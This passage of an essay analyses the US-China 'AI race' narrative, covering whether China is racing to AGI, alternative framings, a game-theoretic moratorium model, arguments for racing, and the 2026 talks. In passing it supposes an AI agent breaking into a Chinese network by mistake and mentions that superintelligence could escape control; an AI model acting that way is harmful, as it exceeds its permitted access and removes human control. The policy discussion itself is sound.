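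This evidence shows that China is competing hard and wants to catch up, but it doesn't show that the state is trying to build AGI before the United States does. Companies that are behind have commercial reasons to copy the leader, and a founder's ambitions are not government policy. Still, Xi's language makes it hard to treat the rivalry as an American invention. Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" is defensible only for the narrower story about superintelligence and world dominance.

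Two doubts remain about that narrower claim. A secret programme would not appear in the AI+ Initiative, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* claims only that China does not seem to be racing in public. China may also be holding back because it lacks the means to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital, to bet everything on computing power and AGI. If so, nobody knows what they would do if they had as many chips as their American rivals.

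### Whether China responded to words or to acts

China's clearest reactions have been to American actions. After the export controls, Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented computing power through the cloud and worked harder to make their own chips. DeepSeek trained a competitive model on weaker chips by using them more efficiently. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to build a completely self-reliant chip supply chain. Any government that lost access to an important product might do the same, even without any American talk of a race. China had also been subsidising its chip industry through a national fund since 2014, so the controls strengthened an existing policy.

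The evidence that words alone matter is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted this kind of harm, but the evidence is one person's remark about a document that contains policies as well as rhetoric.

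Race rhetoric could also affect China through the chip controls. If belief in a race to AGI led American officials to keep and tighten the controls, and China responded to them, then the rhetoric had an effect even if nobody in Beijing listened to the speeches. This resembles the simple game in which a government starts racing because it sees its rival do so, but the result is different. China has visibly sped up its effort to make its own chips and cheaper models, while by late 2026 there was still no public sign that the Chinese state was racing to AGI. On the available evidence, then, the rhetoric has not produced the race it described.

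### Cause or symptom

A sceptic can accept all these cases and still deny that the narrative caused anything. Companies usually dislike regulation that costs them money, and Facebook would have resisted new rules in 2018 even if China had no technology industry. On this view, China is a convenient argument for lobbyists, who would otherwise find another and get much the same results.

Trump's decision to revoke Biden's executive order on AI fits this view well. He revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump had been right. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so R1 can't have been the reason.

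A convenient argument can still affect policy. A senator can't easily tell voters that a safety rule should fail because it would cost a donor money, but can say that the rule would help China. Sacks of New America called it an "open secret" in Washington that people can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. That is an exaggeration, since 99 senators voted against the ban on state AI regulation. Nobody knows how much the China argument adds to ordinary lobbying, because there is no way to observe how the same bills would have fared without it.

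Alarm about China rose after real events, such as the Chinese plan of 2017 and the release of R1, so a sceptic may also say that the rhetoric simply follows the rivalry. But if rivalry determined policy, policy should have been steadier. China was a serious competitor both when Biden restricted chip sales and when Trump loosened the restrictions. On 21 May 2026, Trump refused to sign the order on reviewing new models. He signed it on 2 June, after the review was shortened and Wiles, Bessent and several AI executives pressed him to sign. China was just as close behind on both dates, so Trump had more room to choose than his talk of protecting the lead implied.

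## Other ways to frame AI competition, and the case for keeping the race frame

If politicians have room to choose their AI policy, they can also choose how to describe the competition. In a 2018 paper, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh briefly explored ways of presenting the "rush to develop powerful AI" that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. They also considered how AI researchers should respond to the risks of a race.

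In his 2019 slides, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in an ideal world, a globally cooperative venture would build AGI safely, and people everywhere would be convinced that they would share in the benefits. He suggested working on models for a joint AGI project and for a worldwide benefits agreement, and asked what would be "good enough". A benefits agreement would make coming second less frightening, because a country that expects a share of the gains loses less if a rival gets there first. But the winner would have to hand over those gains just when nobody could force it to.

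### What researchers can say

Researchers have some influence over a race, because companies compete for a small number of them and governments need them to judge how close AGI is. But a researcher who warns that a race would be disastrous also tells people that one may be under way. The slides leave this as a question for discussion: "How do we talk about an AGI race?" If researchers stay silent, though, they leave the subject to companies and politicians who gain from race rhetoric.

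A warning about an AI race may encourage a government to race by convincing it that its rivals will, or discourage it by making winning look more dangerous. GovAI's survey experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger, since only one of its two warnings changed opinion. Specific warnings probably help more than general ones. If a researcher says that a particular company cut its testing from six weeks to one, the public has something to act on, whereas hearing that "the world is racing to AGI" mostly leads each government to expect the others to race.

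Some researchers now reject the race frame outright. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers across the world, says that presenting AI progress as an adversarial race between global powers serves no nation's population. It adds that a well-publicised accident can set back adoption everywhere, as happened with nuclear energy and space shuttles. That argument might persuade even a government bent on winning. The paper also calls for leading developers to report more about their systems. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know each other's capabilities can become less careful, so it may matter whether the reports cover safety practices or how close each company is to the next breakthrough.

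### Whether there is a finish line

Several later proposals challenge the belief that whoever comes first gets everything. Verity Harding, formerly DeepMind's first global head of policy, directs the Cambridge project behind *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology published in June 2026. In her essay, quoted by Computer Weekly, she argues that AI has no finish line at which a country has won. She says people who believe in one without knowing where it is have only one rule to follow: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

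Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, would replace "winning the AI race" with "win the AI future". In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, because Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. He would rather America build more power plants, revive manufacturing and get companies to use AI. Chatham House suggested judging a country's success by how open and transparent its institutions are, as well as by raw scale.

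These phrases may not reduce the pressure much. A minister could oppose a safety rule in the name of "the AI future" as easily as "the AI race." The Trump administration has already moved from a race to AGI to a race for markets, which has no obvious finish line either, but its officials still treated regulation as a handicap.

Analysts also disagree about the facts. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, thinks the word "race" fits if AI will matter more than nuclear weapons and the United States and China are in a struggle like the Second World War, when being first to the bomb mattered. He thinks it fits less well if their struggle is more like the Cold War. According to a July 2026 analysis by oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two countries, while other states can only choose between kinds of dependence.

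Contributors to the Cambridge anthology disagree about how far to drop the idea of competition. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, special envoys for the AI summit in Paris, reject the race framing altogether. Harding thinks competition between nations is inevitable. Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, draws on Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence if they become complacent about new technology. A politician could easily use that warning to argue for hurrying.

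### Rivalry with rules

Harding offers the Space Race as a better model than an arms race, because diplomacy turned a dangerous rivalry into one with rules. History partly supports her. In January 1967, two and a half years before the first moon landing, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and bars any country from claiming the moon, but it did not require either superpower to stop competing.

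The treaty did not make the race safe for its crews. On the day it was signed, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts, whose spacecraft NASA was preparing on a tight schedule. Three months later, a Soviet cosmonaut died in Soyuz 1, which had launched despite known faults. The Space Race is therefore a good precedent for limiting what rivals do to each other, but a poor one for preventing them from cutting corners on safety.

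Space-race language also brings back the idea of a single winner, which Harding wants to drop. Ulnicane (2023), in *Against the new space race*, objects that this language presents technology as a zero-sum game, presses governments to regulate less and favours high technology over social problems. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan says America and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The rules for space are also less settled than the analogy suggests. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* quotes Scott Pace, executive director of the National Space Council under Trump, denying that outer space is a "global commons".

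Martha Lane Fox, a British entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, compares AI with aviation instead. Airlines and manufacturers compete hard, but regulators test and review every new tool, and the whole industry learns from each accident. Mandatory testing directly addresses corner-cutting, because a company can't gain by skipping a test that all its rivals must also pass.

Aviation also shows how competition can weaken such a system. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to match a new Airbus, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. China was the first country to ground the plane, and the United States followed two days later. Rival states could act on the same safety evidence, but only after the crashes had produced it. Learning from accidents won't be enough if nobody can recover from the worst AI accident.

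### Making safety worth sharing

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung focus on safety research in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They doubt that limits on AI capabilities would hold for long, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Joint research on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, could succeed even if a treaty fails. They would begin by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

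A country can also do this research alone and give away the results. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing it served American interests because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, since no state gains if its rival loses control of it. This proposal is attractive partly because a government can adopt it while still believing it is in a race.

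The comparison is weaker for techniques that also make AI more useful. A lock on a warhead doesn't improve the warhead, but training a model on human ratings of its answers, which began partly as alignment research, helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Officials who fear China's progress will want to know which kind of technique they are being asked to give away, and often nobody will be sure.

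Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Dung is also a co-author of this paper. In their model, two states each choose between pausing, for maximum safety, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends most on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely.

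In a simplified version of the model, the two states are equally capable and a state that races alone always wins. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0, and a catastrophe −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. A state that races alone gets 0.85 − 0.15C. If C is above about 2.3, a state does better to pause when its rival pauses. It still does better to race if it expects its rival to race, because it faces the risk of catastrophe either way. In the full model, a high enough C can make each state pause whatever the other does.

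C is a belief about danger, so talk about AI can change it, just as race rhetoric changes beliefs about the rival. In Time in 2023, the researcher Katja Grace argued that AI differs from an ordinary arms race because the AI itself may win. Nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she had surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Roussel and colleagues take opinion polls and statements by scientists as signs that C is rising. In one of those polls, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But they concede that the room for a moratorium still looks limited, and American polls are weak evidence of what Xi Jinping believes.

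### The case for racing

Some of the most serious advocates of racing agree that powerful AI is dangerous, but think it would be more dangerous if an authoritarian state had it first. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies "seeks to gain a clear advantage" in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its supply chains, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would then use AI for military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wanted to share the benefits widely, but Amodei's coalition would get ahead before it bargained with other countries.

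Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that safety is a reason to move fast. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could "cash in" part of it to work on alignment. He thought Washington could also use the lead to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

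The AI Action Plan makes a less dramatic case, predicting that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. This case does not depend on superintelligence, so someone who rejects the idea of a decisive strategic advantage can still accept it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went much further in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, calling Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

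If these people are right about the stakes, gentler language has a drawback, because democracies find it hard to spend heavily on a danger that voters can't see. Within a year of Sputnik, Congress had created NASA and passed a large education spending programme, which it might not have done for a "shared scientific challenge". The Manhattan Project is an even harder case for critics of race rhetoric. American scientists urged the government on because they feared a German bomb. Germany never came close to building one, but nobody in Washington could be sure of that in 1942, and wrongly assuming there was no race could have been disastrous. The project continued even after the Allies had good evidence, by late 1944, that there was no German bomb.

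The most dramatic version of this case has a problem, because its premises also apply to China. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, an American race for it would raise the risk of a great-power war. A long American lead would allow the time for safety work that Aschenbrenner wants, but it would also give Beijing a reason to attack. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* raises the possibility that if China took talk of Western domination seriously, it would seize Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

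The leader in an AI race also might not use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed it would, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Trump briefly postponed even a voluntary review, citing the need to protect America's lead. Another president might be more willing to slow down, but years of telling voters that any delay helps China would make that harder.

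### Competing without giving up safety

These objections are weaker against the Action Plan's case, because China is unlikely to start a war over market share and technical standards. But if the prize is an ordinary economic and military advantage, it is not worth a serious risk of catastrophe. Writers in Lawfare make this argument. They accept that American superiority in AI can be beneficial "on the margin" and that the government should protect it, but they see no reason to drop the cost-benefit analysis that regulators apply to every other technology. The Action Plan itself calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems and for government testing of advanced models for security risks, so it evidently does not assume that winning requires ignoring safety.

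Cooperation with China is harder to win support for. *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, a Washington Examiner column, calls direct cooperation on catastrophic risks and autonomous weapons "an illusion", though it doesn't rule it out. Babic and Wong (2026), who consider "AI race" a misnomer, criticise Amodei for stressing safety at home while promoting the narrative of an arms race abroad. Yet a government can withhold chips from a rival and still talk to it about accidents. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and in 1972 agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea, while each was aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at the other.

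### The talks of late 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 were a rough test of whether race rhetoric rules out cooperation. Rendall and colleagues note that by mid-September Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That month, after a summit with China, the United States also announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel is useful even to governments that distrust each other. Without one, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by mistake, Beijing would have to guess whether it was an attack.

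Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

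In November 2024, by contrast, Biden's White House stated in writing that he and Xi agreed humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment Bessent described is much broader because it would also cover conventional weapons, but neither side has published wording the other could hold it to. Race rhetoric did not stop the two governments from talking. It may have made them less willing to write anything down, though vague summit promises are also common on subjects that nobody describes as a race.

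Britain wants something more definite. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The proposal has no signatories so far. Washington and Beijing have already endorsed human control in general terms, so that part should be the easiest to agree on. A government that believes it is in a race will find disclosure and independent checks harder to accept, because they would also reveal something about its developers' progress.
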